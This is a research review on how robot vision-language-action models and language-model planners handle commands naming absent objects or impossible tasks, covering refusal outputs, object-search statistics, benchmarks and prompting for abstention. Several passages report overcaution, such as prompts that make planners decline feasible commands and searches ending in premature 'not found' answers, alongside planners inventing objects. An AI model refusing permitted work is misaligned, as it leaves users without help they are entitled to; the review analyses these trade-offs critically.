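When given a command for a different task, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in only 0.4% of runs, π0 in 9.6% and π0.5 in 13.2%. These commands were feasible, so the results don't directly measure refusal. But they show that a robot that puts the bowl on the plate when asked for a teapot may be doing what it does in that scene regardless of the request.

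Fang and colleagues also removed the trained task's object from the scene. The three models' average success at the new task rose from 20% to 40% with the same commands. The familiar object had been drawing the arm away from the one named in the command.

The same problem appeared on a real arm running π0.5, trained on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups in a row, most of the demonstrations used the middle one. The gripper touched the left cup in two of the ten trials where the command specified it, and the right cup in three of ten.

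### Commands that still have an effect

The picture can't fully explain the models' behaviour. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task about as often with no command as with an impossible one, as expected if it relied only on the picture. But π0 completed the original task three times as often with an impossible command as with none. The studies use different mixtures of tasks, which may account for some of this gap. The rest suggests that a command with one false detail still prompts the model to do the familiar task, perhaps because of the words that the researchers left unchanged.

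*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) offers another reason for the low rates without a command. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the parts that generate movement reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to direction words, but comparatively little to the name of an object that didn't exist. An empty command may therefore disrupt a model simply because it is unusual. The weak reaction to nonexistent objects is more relevant here, because a model whose movements hardly change when "bowl" becomes "teapot" will keep reaching for the bowl.

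*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports 21,350 LIBERO runs in which the command was either swapped for that of another valid task in the same scene or degraded step by step into gibberish. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the command where the layout of the training scenes predicted the task.

In π0.5, the words of the command may even cause the error. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested the model with the target object in a new place. The network's attention, which determines which parts of the input feed into each calculation, followed the named object there, but the arm mostly repeated the movement it had learned for that command. The researchers then blocked two routes from the command to the movement, one through the parts of the image that match the object's name and one straight from the words to the action. They concluded that the route through the image already guided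 the arm, but that the direct route overrode it.

So a VLA can contain information about where an object is without acting on it. It could also fail to act on information that an object is nowhere in view, but the experiment tested objects that had moved, not missing ones.

Both groups that describe the habit of relying on pictures also propose a way to strengthen the command. Fang and colleagues run the model twice, once with the command and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

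action = action without command + ω × (action with command − action without command)

Suppose the arm would move 2 cm to the left without a command and 1 cm to the right with one. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, it moves 2.5 cm to the right. Training a separate network to supply the movement without a command raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced the share of runs in which it fell back on the trained task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Lian and colleagues instead change the training to reward actions from which the command could be guessed. Neither method gives the robot a way to refuse. The calculation always produces a movement, even when the command names a teapot that isn't there.

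### An output for refusal

Some VLAs contain a language model that can still write words, and developers can train it to do so. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What?* with a model that receives a camera picture and a text giving the robot type, the task and the arm's last few joint positions. The model already produced its movements as a sequence of tokens, the units in which language models produce text, so the same network could also write a sentence.

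The training data came from nine tasks in RLBench, a simulator, with 800 recorded runs per task. The researchers altered the commands in two ways:

- In about 65% of the runs, a tenth of the steps carried a command that named a plausible but absent object. For a scene with a jar, "close the blue safe" came with the answer "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?"
- About 20% of the runs had a nonsensical command, such as opening "the top elephant" in a scene with a drawer. The answer was that the robot couldn't find an elephant, and the interaction ended.

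Offering the jar is a declared substitution, and ending the interaction over the elephant is declining. At test time, the software first checks the model's sentence and moves the arm only if the model has accepted the command.

The trained model detected every command that named a plausible but absent object. It detected all the nonsensical commands in seven tasks and 80% in each of the other two, an average of 95.6%. The paper's text gives 97.78% for nonsensical commands, but that is the average over both kinds. The paper and its published abstract also give different figures for the overall gains, so the results for each task are safer to rely on. The comparison model detected none, which is unsurprising because it was trained only on valid commands and had no examples of objections.

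On valid commands, the trained model succeeded in 42.7% of runs and the comparison model in 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so learning to object did not visibly reduce skill. The combined score averages detection with success on valid commands, so a robot that does nothing useful can still get a misleadingly high score. In the jar task, the trained model never closed the jar on valid commands but still scored 50% because it objected to every false one.

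Hsieh and colleagues don't report how often the model objected to valid commands. A run that began with such an objection can't have succeeded, so the rate of these objections can't exceed the failure rate. It was at most 8% for sliding a block, where the model succeeded in 92% of runs, but could have been as high as 84% for taking meat off a grill, where it succeeded in 16%.

It is unclear what the model learned to detect. Each scene belongs to one of the nine training tasks, so the model could have learned that jar scenes go with the word "jar" and objected to any other noun. This would be the same reliance on familiar scenes as before, except that here it helps the model catch false premises. Such a model would wrongly reject "close the safe" in a scene with both a jar and a safe. The researchers acknowledge that their scenes contain few distracting objects and their commands are short.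 They also haven't tested the model on a real robot or in a conversation of several turns, so it is unclear how it would respond if the user said they did not mean the jar.

### Refusal on a real arm

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had taken a similar approach two months earlier. A language model reads the command, and a separate network moves the arm. For each command, the language model produces either a token that passes the goal on or a token that rejects the command. The software turns the rejection token into a block of zeros, which stops the arm. The language model also writes a sentence, but its template contains only an apology and a repeat of the command, so the user doesn't learn what was missing.

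Training used 14,253 faulty instructions alongside ordinary demonstrations. Most were valid commands with a word replaced. For example, a request to push the blue block became a request to push an orange block that didn't exist. Others referred to an absent object, or asked for a movement the arm couldn't make or something dangerous or irrelevant.

In the main test, the robot received one faulty instruction followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The success rates exclude the faulty instruction, so they show only its effect on later tasks. When RoboFlamingo, one of the comparison models, was asked for an orange block that wasn't there, it picked up a red one and put it in the cabinet. The next command was to lift the red block from the table, but the block was no longer there.

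The table gives the percentage of runs in which each system completed the next valid task.

| System | Without a faulty instruction first | After a faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Movement network, trained to keep still | 65.2 | 43.7 |
| RoboFlamingo, trained not to act | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o as a filter, with the movement network | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| RationalVLA | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Training a model to stay still when given a faulty instruction worked poorly in both systems that relied on it. Song and colleagues present their own system, RationalVLA, as the best, and it completed the most tasks, largely because it better understood unfamiliar wording. But it lost almost seven points to faulty instructions, while GPT-4o, which received only a prompt and no training on such instructions, lost less than one. The training data may have differed between the two columns of results, so the exact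 size of each loss is uncertain.

The same caution applies to the trials on a real arm, because most of the gap between RationalVLA and the system with GPT-4o was present even without a faulty instruction. After a command involving an absent watermelon, an absent cup or a watermelon out of reach, RationalVLA completed the next task in 80% of runs, and the system with GPT-4o in 8.3%. On reworded tasks with no faulty instruction before them, the success rates were 85% and 16.7%.

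Developers have used the same kind of output for ambiguous commands. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) describes a model that should output a request for clarification when, for instance, the user asks for the red block and there are two. Its benchmark also requires the model to carry out unambiguous commands correctly, so a model that always output such a request would fail. An equivalent test for absent objects would give a trained model the command "close the safe" in scenes with and without a safe, and report wrongful refusals separately from clumsy attempts. Hou and colleagues' paired runs come close to this design, but all eight of their models were general VLAs without a standard way to refuse.

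## How much searching justifies saying that an object is not there?

A robot that answers "I don't see a safe in the current scene" is describing a single camera image. The user needs to know whether there is a safe in the room, or anywhere in the home, and one image is rarely enough to tell.

### Closed and open scene descriptions

A scene description is closed if it lists every object in the home that a command could refer to, and open if the home may contain others. If the description is closed, the planner can decline straight away when an object isn't listed. If it is open, declining may be a false refusal, as with the washing machine in the unexplored cellar. Ding and colleagues point out that engineers still often build robot planners on the closed-world assumption, which treats the description as closed.

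Chakraborty and colleagues' scoring treats each object list as complete. Each of Yeke and colleagues' photographs shows only part of a home, so a robot shown one could truthfully say "I can't see a rubber duck" but not "You don't have a rubber duck".

With an open description, the planner can include looking for the object in its plan, as AutoGPT+P does with its Explore tool. *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search* (2026) describes a planner that treats searching as one of its possible actions. The robot looks through containers and replans when it finds something new. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), the planner guesses what its model of the environment lacks and plans with the guess. This resembles inventing an object, but the robot then acts to check the guess.

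### What a fruitless search shows

In this invented example, a user asks for a mug that is probably in the kitchen. The chance that it is there is 0.8. The robot has viewed 85% of the places in the kitchen where the mug could be, and its detector, the software that recognises objects in camera pictures, recognises a visible mug 90% of the time. If the mug is there, the robot misses it with probability

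1 − 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.235

If the robot finds nothing, the chance that the mug is there all the same is

(0.8 × 0.235) ÷ (0.8 × 0.235 + 0.2) = 0.188 ÷ 0.388 ≈ 48%

In 100 such kitchens, 80 would contain the mug, and the robot would miss it in about 19 of those. It would also find nothing in the 20 kitchens without a mug. So in about 19 of the 39 searches that found nothing, the mug would be in the kitchen.

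If the robot views every possible place, it misses the mug only 10% of the time, so the chance that the mug is there after a failed search falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 29%. The table shows two more cases.

| Chance before the search | Places viewed | Looks | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85% | One | 48% |
| 0.8 | 100% | One | 29% |
| 0.8 | 100% | Two, with unrelated errors | 4% |
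| 0.05 | 85% | One | 1% |

The last row could describe a search for a rubber duck in a kitchen. A quick look is enough to rule it out because it was already unlikely to be there. An object is usually likely to be where the user says it is, but people misremember. Su and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which people recalled an item's location incorrectly in about one of every seven attempts, so 0.8 is a realistic starting probability.

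Suppose the robot may say "The mug isn't in the kitchen" only if the chance of being wrong is 5% or less. If the initial probability that a mug is there is 0.8, the robot needs a search that would find a mug that is present about 98.7% of the time. A single complete look with this detector is much less reliable than that.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, apply the same reasoning to each surface in a home. After a failed look, their system updates the weight of every surface:

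new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − *p* × *c*)

Here *p* is the probability that the robot detects and confirms a visible object, and *c* is the share of the surface that the camera saw. With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.85, the second factor is 0.235, as in the mug example. If the camera saw none of the surface, the factor is 1, so failing to find the object is no evidence that it isn't there.

The researchers also built a version whose memory treated every surface as fully seen on every earlier tour of the home. Its estimates of how often an object was on each surface added up to 2.32, less than half the true total of 4.76, compared with 5.10 for the full system. The totals exceed 1 because an object counts for several neighbouring patches. The simplified version found the object in 52.0% of searches, compared with 58.7% for the full system, though that gap could be due to chance.

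*Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies* (2025) uses a much harsher rule, which sets the chance that an object is in a place to zero once the robot has visited that place and not found it. In the example, this would replace the 48% with certainty that the kitchen has no mug.

### Looking again

The 4% in the table assumes that the detector's errors on two looks are unrelated. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, tested this assumption with a four-legged robot and a vision-language model that checked its camera pictures. The model missed the target in 21 of the 63 pictures where a person could see it, and the miss rate varied widely by object. It found an orange traffic cone in all 16 pictures but missed a blue office chair in 10 of 15 and a red stool in 10 of 16. At the stool's miss rate, a complete look at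 the kitchen that found nothing would lower the chance that the object is there only from 80% to 71%.

The robot then left and returned to each of eight viewpoints six times, with the object always in view. Consecutive looks from the same viewpoint gave the same result 90% of the time. After a miss, the next look also missed 87% of the time. If the mug detector repeated its misses that often, two complete looks would leave a 26% chance that the mug was there, instead of 4%. The researchers chose the viewpoints deliberately, so 87% is an illustration, not a general rate.

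With the objects removed, the model correctly reported finding nothing on every repeat visit. But it had also reported finding nothing in all six attempts at the three viewpoints where the blue chair was in plain sight. A rule that uses only these reports therefore can't distinguish an absent chair from one the model failed to detect. Showing the model an earlier picture of the chair didn't help, and neither did requiring misses from different positions before concluding that the chair was absent. A broader search term recovered about half of the original misses, but the model then accepted a different chair in one picture.

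Shrote and colleagues therefore don't let their robot conclude that an object is gone. If the robot doesn't find the object in the remembered place, it stops treating that place as a destination and searches elsewhere, but it keeps the memory in case the object turns up in that place later.

A robot can also overestimate how much it has viewed. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a test of agents that have to search, inspect and try things out, incomplete exploration was the most common cause of failure. In 27 to 29% of all failures, an object stayed hidden because the agent never opened a drawer, cabinet or box, or never lifted a cover. The agents had usually noticed the hiding place. In the mug example, the inside of a closed cupboard is part of the 15% that the robot hasn't viewed, even if it has seen the door clearly.

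### VLN-NF

Su and colleagues built the VLN-NF benchmark to test whether an agent searches a room properly before it reports that an object isn't there. They started from REVERIE, a set of instructions that send a simulated robot to an object in a scanned building, and rewrote each suitable instruction:

1. GPT-3.5 replaces the object with another that could plausibly be in the room but isn't on the room's object list. It changes the verb if necessary.
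2. An object detector looks for the new object in every panoramic picture of the room.
3. If the detector finds it, the software rejects the replacement and tries another.
4. If not, the new instruction enters the benchmark, paired with the original.

For example, an instruction to go to the laundry room and turn off the exhaust fan became an instruction to go there and sit on the stool. "Not found" refers only to the named room, so there may be a stool elsewhere in the house. People checked 5% of the instruction pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The main test has 718 pairs from ten buildings that weren't in the training data. Both instructions in a pair share the building, the starting point and the room, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

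The main score, REV-SPL, is the average over all runs of

*R* × *D* × *C* × ℓ ÷ max(*p*, ℓ) × min(1, *p* ÷ ℓ)

- *R* is 1 if the agent enters the right room and 0 if it doesn't.
- *D* is 1 if the agent correctly decides between "found" and "not found", and 0 otherwise.
- *C* is the share of the room's labelled objects that came into the agent's view.
- ℓ ÷ max(*p*, ℓ) lowers the score if the agent's path inside the room, *p*, is longer than a reference path, ℓ.
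- min(1, *p* ÷ ℓ) lowers the score if the agent's path is shorter than the reference path.

If the instruction gives a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the reference path visits the viewpoints from which the original object was visible. Otherwise, it moves through the room towards whatever reveals the most new objects.

Suppose the reference path is 10 metres long. An agent that correctly answers "not found" after 5 metres, having seen 70% of the objects, scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.35. One that sees every object but walks 20 metres scores 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that answers from the doorway without moving scores 0, even if it is right. A score of 0 is sensible when the object is absent, but the published formula also covers objects that are present, so an agent that spots the exhaust fan from the doorway and stops there also scores 0, although it has done what the user wanted.

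| System | Reached the room (%) | Reached it and decided correctly (%) | Objects seen (%) | REV-SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, trained on the benchmark | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 5.6 |

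ROAM, Su and colleagues' own system, reached the room and decided correctly in 37.6% of runs, but it scored only 6.1 because the score also includes terms for coverage and path length. Those terms averaged about 16% in the correct runs, and most of that loss probably came from paths much longer or shorter than the reference. Many users would still prefer the GPT-4o version, which was right more often, but it scored lower because it walked more than twice as far inside the room.

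The agents were weak at judging whether the object was there. Among runs that reached the room, ROAM with GPT-3.5 was right in 64%, DUET in 63% and MapGPT in 47%, compared with about 50% for an agent that always gave the same answer. ROAM therefore outperformed DUET mainly because it was better at getting to the room and looking around it.

### Early surrender

DUET is a navigation network that originally had no way to report a missing object. Su and colleagues added a NOT-FOUND output and trained the network to imitate the reference paths. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and nothing in the training data marks when a search is complete. The network can therefore learn to output NOT-FOUND without learning how much it must see first. Small departures from the training paths also lead it to views where its decision to stop is unreliable.

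A NOT-FOUND option in a prompt had a similar weakness. NavGPT, a language-model planner, walked only about a quarter as far inside the room as ROAM with GPT-3.5. The published results don't show how many "not found" answers came too early, so the short paths and low coverage are only indirect evidence that searches ended too soon.

ROAM gets the robot to the right room with a version of DUET trained only for that step. A language model then directs the search inside the room. At each viewpoint, the model receives a written description of the scene, the objects detected and an estimate of how far the robot could move in each direction before hitting an obstacle. The estimate steers the search towards large unexplored areas. ROAM answers "found" if the detector's confidence in the target reaches a threshold. Otherwise it keeps looking until it meets its stopping criterion, has nowhere new to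 go or uses up its budget.

The language model reached the room in 59.4% of runs with the trained navigator and 7.8% without it. Adding the distance estimates raised coverage from 79.2% to 82.1% and left the share of correct decisions almost unchanged.

A user would want to know both how often ROAM misses an object that is there and how often it claims to find one that isn't, but no published table gives these rates. If ROAM reached the room equally often whether or not the object was there, its 37.6% could reflect anything from 17% correct on present objects and 59% on absent ones to 59% on present objects and 17% on absent ones.

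The paper breaks down the causes of false "not found" answers by ROAM with GPT-3.5. In 55.7% of them, the robot had failed to reach the room, which a simple check of its location would have revealed. Another 31.0% came from problems in recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search.

### When to stop

*Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014), a work of statistical theory, divides a search procedure into three parts: a policy for where to look next, a rule for when to stop, and a rule for the final decision, which may be that the target is missing. Robot experiments often leave out that last possibility. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), the target is always present and running out of budget counts as a failure. In 22 of Wang and colleagues' 150 simulated searches, the object wasn't in the home. All 22 counted as failures, so even a perfect system could succeed in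 at most 85% of the searches. Their weights cover only surfaces, so a failed look moves weight from one surface to another and never towards "not in the home".

Without a limit, a search may never end. *RPT* (2026), a study of target search with real robots, warns that if the detector's threshold is too high, it may never recognise the object and the robot may never stop. Stopping too soon can also make a search fail. In *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), one component raised the success rate by 3.35 percentage points, and 2.55 of those came from preventing premature stops.

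*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up an object that may be in the open, under a cover or missing. The software estimates the probability that each object it has seen is the target, that the target is present but not yet seen, and that the target is absent. The robot can move to two other viewpoints, remove the cover, grasp something or "defer", meaning it grasps nothing.

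In simulation, the system deferred correctly in all five trials without a target, but in none of them when the researchers removed the defer action. The full system succeeded in 19 of the 25 trials overall. One comparison system was also right in all five trials without a target, but it succeeded in only one of its 19 other trials.

The real arm also deferred correctly five times out of five. But when the researchers made the software report that a move to a new viewpoint had failed, the robot deferred in all five trials even though the target was there. Koh and colleagues state that deferring doesn't certify that an object is absent. Their model has no way to register that a look revealed nothing, so an empty view doesn't change how likely "absent" is relative to "present but not yet seen". The robot can therefore stop because it has run out of ways to look, without becoming any surer that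 the object is missing.

### What the robot should report

After the search for the mug, a useful report would be "I looked on the counters and the table. I couldn't see inside the dishwasher or the top cupboard. There is a glass by the sink." The part about what the robot couldn't see may help most, because 12 of the 19 mugs missed in 100 kitchens were in places it hadn't viewed. The other seven were in view but not recognised. A user who hears about the dishwasher may remember loading it.

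If the robot never reached the kitchen, it should say so instead of reporting that there is no mug. It should also make clear whether it searched the room or only its records. *OntoPlan*, which looks objects up in a stored map, replied to one request that it couldn't find the remote control on the side tables in the living rooms on floor B. The reply names the places precisely, but a user could think a robot had just looked there. For another request, the system listed the only three books it had found in the room, which lets the user choose one or correct the request. But when a briefcase was missing from a cabinet, the system only asked for more details about the briefcase and didn't tell the user that it wasn't there.

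The mistake may also lie in another part of the command. Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, study directions that contain an error although the destination exists. Their method must detect the error and identify the faulty words. It also found errors in two widely used sets of test instructions. *I2EDL* (2024) builds on this work with an agent that asks the user, during the journey, about words that may be wrong. A robot that cannot find the mug could similarly ask "Did you mean the kitchen?", since the user may have named the wrong room.

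## Can prompting make a planner say that a task cannot be done?

A robot can search the whole kitchen, find no mug and still plan to fetch one if its language model doesn't write that the task can't be done. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make the model more likely to write this, and it had a large effect on two of the models that Yeke and colleagues tested. Much less is known about how often such changes make a planner decline commands it could have carried out.

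The table lists five methods, from least to most effort. The invented samples are for a robot that has to wash clothes in a bathroom that has no washing machine.

| Method | Sample text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| List the permitted objects and skills | "Objects: clothes, basket, bathtub, shower. Skills: pick up, put down, open, switch on. Use nothing else." |
| Add a "cannot be done" output | "If these are not enough, write CANNOT and name what is missing." |
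| Show examples of declining | "For 'Vacuum the rug' in a room with only a rug and a sofa, the right answer is: CANNOT, no vacuum cleaner." |
| Ask for a feasibility judgement first | "Before planning, name everything the command requires and check that it is available. Can the robot do this, yes or no?" |
| Return the plan with a correction | "Your plan uses a washing machine, but the scene has none. Revise the plan or write CANNOT." |

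### Lists, permission and examples

Listing the available objects or skills does little by itself to make a planner say that a task cannot be done. Chakraborty and colleagues gave their models a list of every object in the scene, and the models still invented others. Yeke and colleagues' default prompt described the robot's abilities as seeing, moving around and handling objects, but in 103 answers GPT-5.4 made up a way to sense something the robot couldn't, such as taking an item to an "odor sensor area" to check whether it smelled bad. The prompt included no instructions for what to write when the robot's abilities weren't enough.

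Yeke and colleagues then tested three longer prompts on 1,000 of their instructions, none of which a robot should simply carry out. The first prompt stated that abstaining was valid and expected, and listed eight grounds for it. The second gave eight examples of abstaining and one example of a task to carry out. The third combined the list and the examples.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 abstained (%) | GPT-5.4 Mini abstained (%) |
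|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Grounds for abstaining | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| Both | 93.6 | 88.6 |

The prompt with examples also told the models that they could abstain, so its results don't isolate the effect of the examples. When the prompt already included the grounds, adding examples made a difference of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, or three instructions out of 1,000. A developer could therefore start with the grounds, which take less work to write than a good set of examples.

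These rates probably overstate how well the prompts would work in a home. The eight grounds match the benchmark's eight categories, and there is an example for each. One example is a refusal to put a chair inside a mug, which is much like the benchmark's case of a keyboard and a cup. The experiment doesn't test whether the models would decline for a reason missing from the prompt, such as a broken appliance. Even with the grounds listed, GPT-5.4 Mini's rates varied from 50% to 97% across most categories.

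The prompt also instructs the model to abstain when the requested object isn't visible in the image. A home robot that followed this rule would refuse to fetch milk from a closed fridge. The benchmark can't reveal this problem because none of its commands can be carried out. The question-answering study by Wu and colleagues did include answerable questions, and a general instruction to abstain made one small model refuse more than half of them.

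### A verdict before the plan

A planner can also judge feasibility as a separate step, answering yes or no before it writes a plan. At that point, it hasn't written any steps that rely on the missing object.

*Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that alternates between written thoughts and calls to software tools. For example, before it plans to put a banana on a plate, it writes that both are in the scene. The planner identified all three impossible tasks among its 24 test scenarios, after five steps on average. Three tasks are too few to estimate a rate, since a planner that identified half of all impossible tasks would get all three right one time in eight.

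A larger test comes from software that operates a computer screen. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) asks a model a yes-or-no question: can the software carry out a given instruction? The test had 54 infeasible instructions, such as clicking a button that doesn't exist, and 510 feasible ones. With the most detailed reasoning prompt, the model rejected 68.5% of the infeasible instructions and 3.3% of the feasible ones. No other prompt in the comparison had a lower rate of false refusals. Across the prompts, there was a trade-off between catching infeasible instructions and accepting feasible ones.

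In *MEGA-GUI*'s test, asking the model to explain its verdict helped keep false refusals low. In Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, more reasoning was mostly associated with fewer abstentions. This difference may be because Yeke and colleagues asked by default for a way to complete the task, so the models reasoned towards a plan, while *MEGA-GUI* asked only whether the task was feasible. However, the tasks and models also differed.

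### CLARA

Park and colleagues introduced a yes-or-no feasibility question for robots in 2023. Their system, CLARA, sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, but it asks the question only if the model's plans disagree with each other:

1. The language model plans for the same command 15 times. Each time, the software chooses different worked examples for the prompt and shuffles the list of objects.
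2. The software turns the objects named in the plans into vectors and calculates the average distance between plans. This average is the uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the command counts as clear and the robot acts.
4. Otherwise, the prompt states the robot's type and possible actions, and the model answers whether the robot can do the task. If the answer contains "yes", the command counts as ambiguous and the robot asks the user a question. If it doesn't, the command counts as infeasible.

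In Park and colleagues' example, the command is "pick a block" and three plans choose the yellow, red and blue blocks. The distances between the three pairs are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so the uncertainty is about 2.2. If all three plans had chosen the red block, it would be 0.

CLARA's uncertainty score measures how much the plans agree, not whether the task is feasible. All 15 plans for washing clothes could begin by opening the same nonexistent washing machine. The uncertainty would then be low, so CLARA would treat the command as clear and never check whether it was possible. In one demonstration, the system was told to do laundry in a simulated kitchen. Its uncertainty was 1.538, just above the threshold of 1.5, and it then correctly answered that it couldn't do the task. If the plans had agreed slightly more, the robot would have gone to a cabinet, the first step of its plan.

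The threshold also affects feasible commands. Park and colleagues set it at the 80th percentile of uncertainty for clear commands, so about one in five clear commands goes on to the feasibility question. A wrong "no" there would be a false refusal.

CLARA was tested on a dataset with three types of robot, for cooking, cleaning and massage, in 15 scenes. GPT-3.5 generated more commands with labels from 105 handwritten goals, and four people checked them and changed about 10% of the labels. The final dataset had 1,749 clear commands, 1,560 ambiguous ones and 1,917 infeasible ones. Some of the infeasible commands were only partly impossible, such as one telling a robot to bake buns and repair the desk.

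With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, CLARA classified 71.0% of the commands correctly. The same model classified 53.2% correctly when asked directly to choose among the three classes. The 71.0% covers all three classes together, so given the class sizes, CLARA could have classified anywhere from about 21% to 100% of the infeasible commands correctly. A trial with a real robot is more informative, despite its size. CLARA classified 16 of 18 commands (89%) correctly, so it must have recognised at least four of the six infeasible ones.

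The published failures include accepting a command the robot couldn't carry out and rejecting one that only needed clarification. A cleaning robot that could only clean and wipe was told to organise a desk, and the model answered that the robot could do it, using an "organize" action that didn't exist. A massage robot was told to give a massage in the kitchen, and the model called this infeasible because the command didn't mention a person. It should have asked who wanted the massage.

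Park and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on their dataset. With 1,000 training examples, it classified 92.6% of the remaining commands correctly. But when they trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, its average accuracy fell to 33.3%, about what random guessing would achieve. A prompt is easier to adapt to a new robot, since a developer can replace the description of the robot's actions.

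### Confidence in an answer

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person which action to take. For each step, a language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model gives each choice a probability. The robot keeps every choice above a threshold, and it acts without asking if only one remains.

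The researchers set the threshold using example situations with known right answers, typically 400. A statistical method called conformal prediction then guarantees that the remaining choices include the right answer at a rate the user specifies, such as 85%. If the person always answers correctly, the robot completes at least that share of its tasks.

The guarantee assumes that the prompt describes the objects in the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the proposed actions. Both assumptions are open to doubt when a command is infeasible. If the right answer is the extra choice, "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action, so the system still assumes that one exists and has not declined the command. The probability assigned to this choice can also be misleading, because GPT-3.5 tended to favor the last two choices whatever they contained.

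The invented example below shows why confidence in an answer isn't evidence that a task is possible. The command is to wash the clothes, the scene has no washing machine, and the threshold is 0.20.

| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| Put the clothes in the washing machine | 0.86 |
| Put the clothes in the basket | 0.06 |
| Put the clothes in the bathtub | 0.04 |
| Switch on the shower | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 |

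Only the washing machine passes the threshold, so the robot goes ahead. The probabilities always add up to 1, so each one measures a choice only relative to the others. The 0.86 reflects how well the action fits the command, and putting clothes in a washing machine is a very good fit for a command to wash them.

A developer could add infeasible commands to the calibration examples, with declining as the right answer. But the guarantee would still hold only on average over all commands. A guarantee of 85% success allows 150 failures in 1,000 commands, so if 50 of those commands were infeasible, the robot could go ahead with all 50 and still meet the guarantee.

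Later systems try to include feasibility in the score. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. Derner has the model classify the command itself as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, where "infeasible" means that the robot lacks an object, location or capability it needs. The software shuffles the four descriptions for each command, which limits the effect of any bias toward certain positions, and takes a vote over ten answers. The model's probability for "infeasible" then at least concerns whether the robot can carry out the command, though the model can still be confidently wrong.

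### Returning the plan with a correction

Chakraborty and colleagues gave models commands that didn't match the scene and tested whether they would correct their goals after one of two feedback messages. In the general message, the researchers told the model that its response was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to refine the response. In the specific message, they named the objects the model had invented, said that the scene didn't contain them, and made the same request.

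The table gives POPE rates in VirtualHome, the share of absent objects that a model mentioned.

| Model | Alteration | No feedback (%) | General notice (%) | Objects named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Distractor added | 60.51 | 45.99 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | Object removed | 36.60 | 30.93 | 5.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Scene replaced | 66.45 | 59.12 | 25.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Distractor added | 81.02 | 65.48 | 5.28 |
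| Gemma 2 9B | Object removed | 46.56 | 42.96 | 19.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Scene replaced | 66.78 | 60.59 | 34.69 |
| Qwen 14B | Distractor added | 72.69 | 47.72 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 14B | Object removed | 47.59 | 41.24 | 17.35 |
| Qwen 14B | Scene replaced | 70.68 | 55.37 | 42.35 |

Naming the objects worked better than the general notice in every row, but its effect depended on the alteration. Qwen 14B dropped almost every distractor, yet it still mentioned 42.35% of the missing objects when the scene had been replaced. A distractor is easy to drop because a correct goal remains without it. In a replaced scene, nothing in the original goal is possible, so the model would have to give up the whole goal. Neither message gave the model that option. Adding "or write CANNOT", as in the sample at the start, might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

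A lower rate may not mean that the models declined more often. A model that replaced the washing machine with the shower would also lower its POPE rate, and the feedback results don't include the share of empty goals. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may respond better to corrections.

The more effective message has a practical drawback, because the absent objects must be identified before software can name them. The researchers knew which objects were absent because they had created the mismatches themselves. A household robot would need a separate program to compare the plan with the scene description. Once that program detected that the washing machine was missing, it could block the plan without querying the language model again.

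The general notice doesn't need a list of objects, but the software still needs a rule for when to send it. If it sent the notice after every plan, it would also tell the model that correct plans were wrong. The feedback results cover only the altered prompts, so they don't show how many correct plans this would spoil.

### The cost of false refusals

Suppose a household gives its robot 1,000 commands, of which 50 are infeasible. In this invented example, a prompt makes the planner decline 90% of the infeasible commands and, by mistake, 10% of the others:

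correct refusals = 0.90 × 50 = 45

mistaken refusals = 0.10 × 950 = 95

The planner declines 140 commands, and 95 of those refusals (68%) are mistaken. A user who kept hearing "I can't do that" from a planner about tasks it could do would soon stop believing it. The table applies the same calculation to two pairs of rates measured in screen operation and question answering, so the results illustrate the range of possible outcomes, not how well household planners perform.

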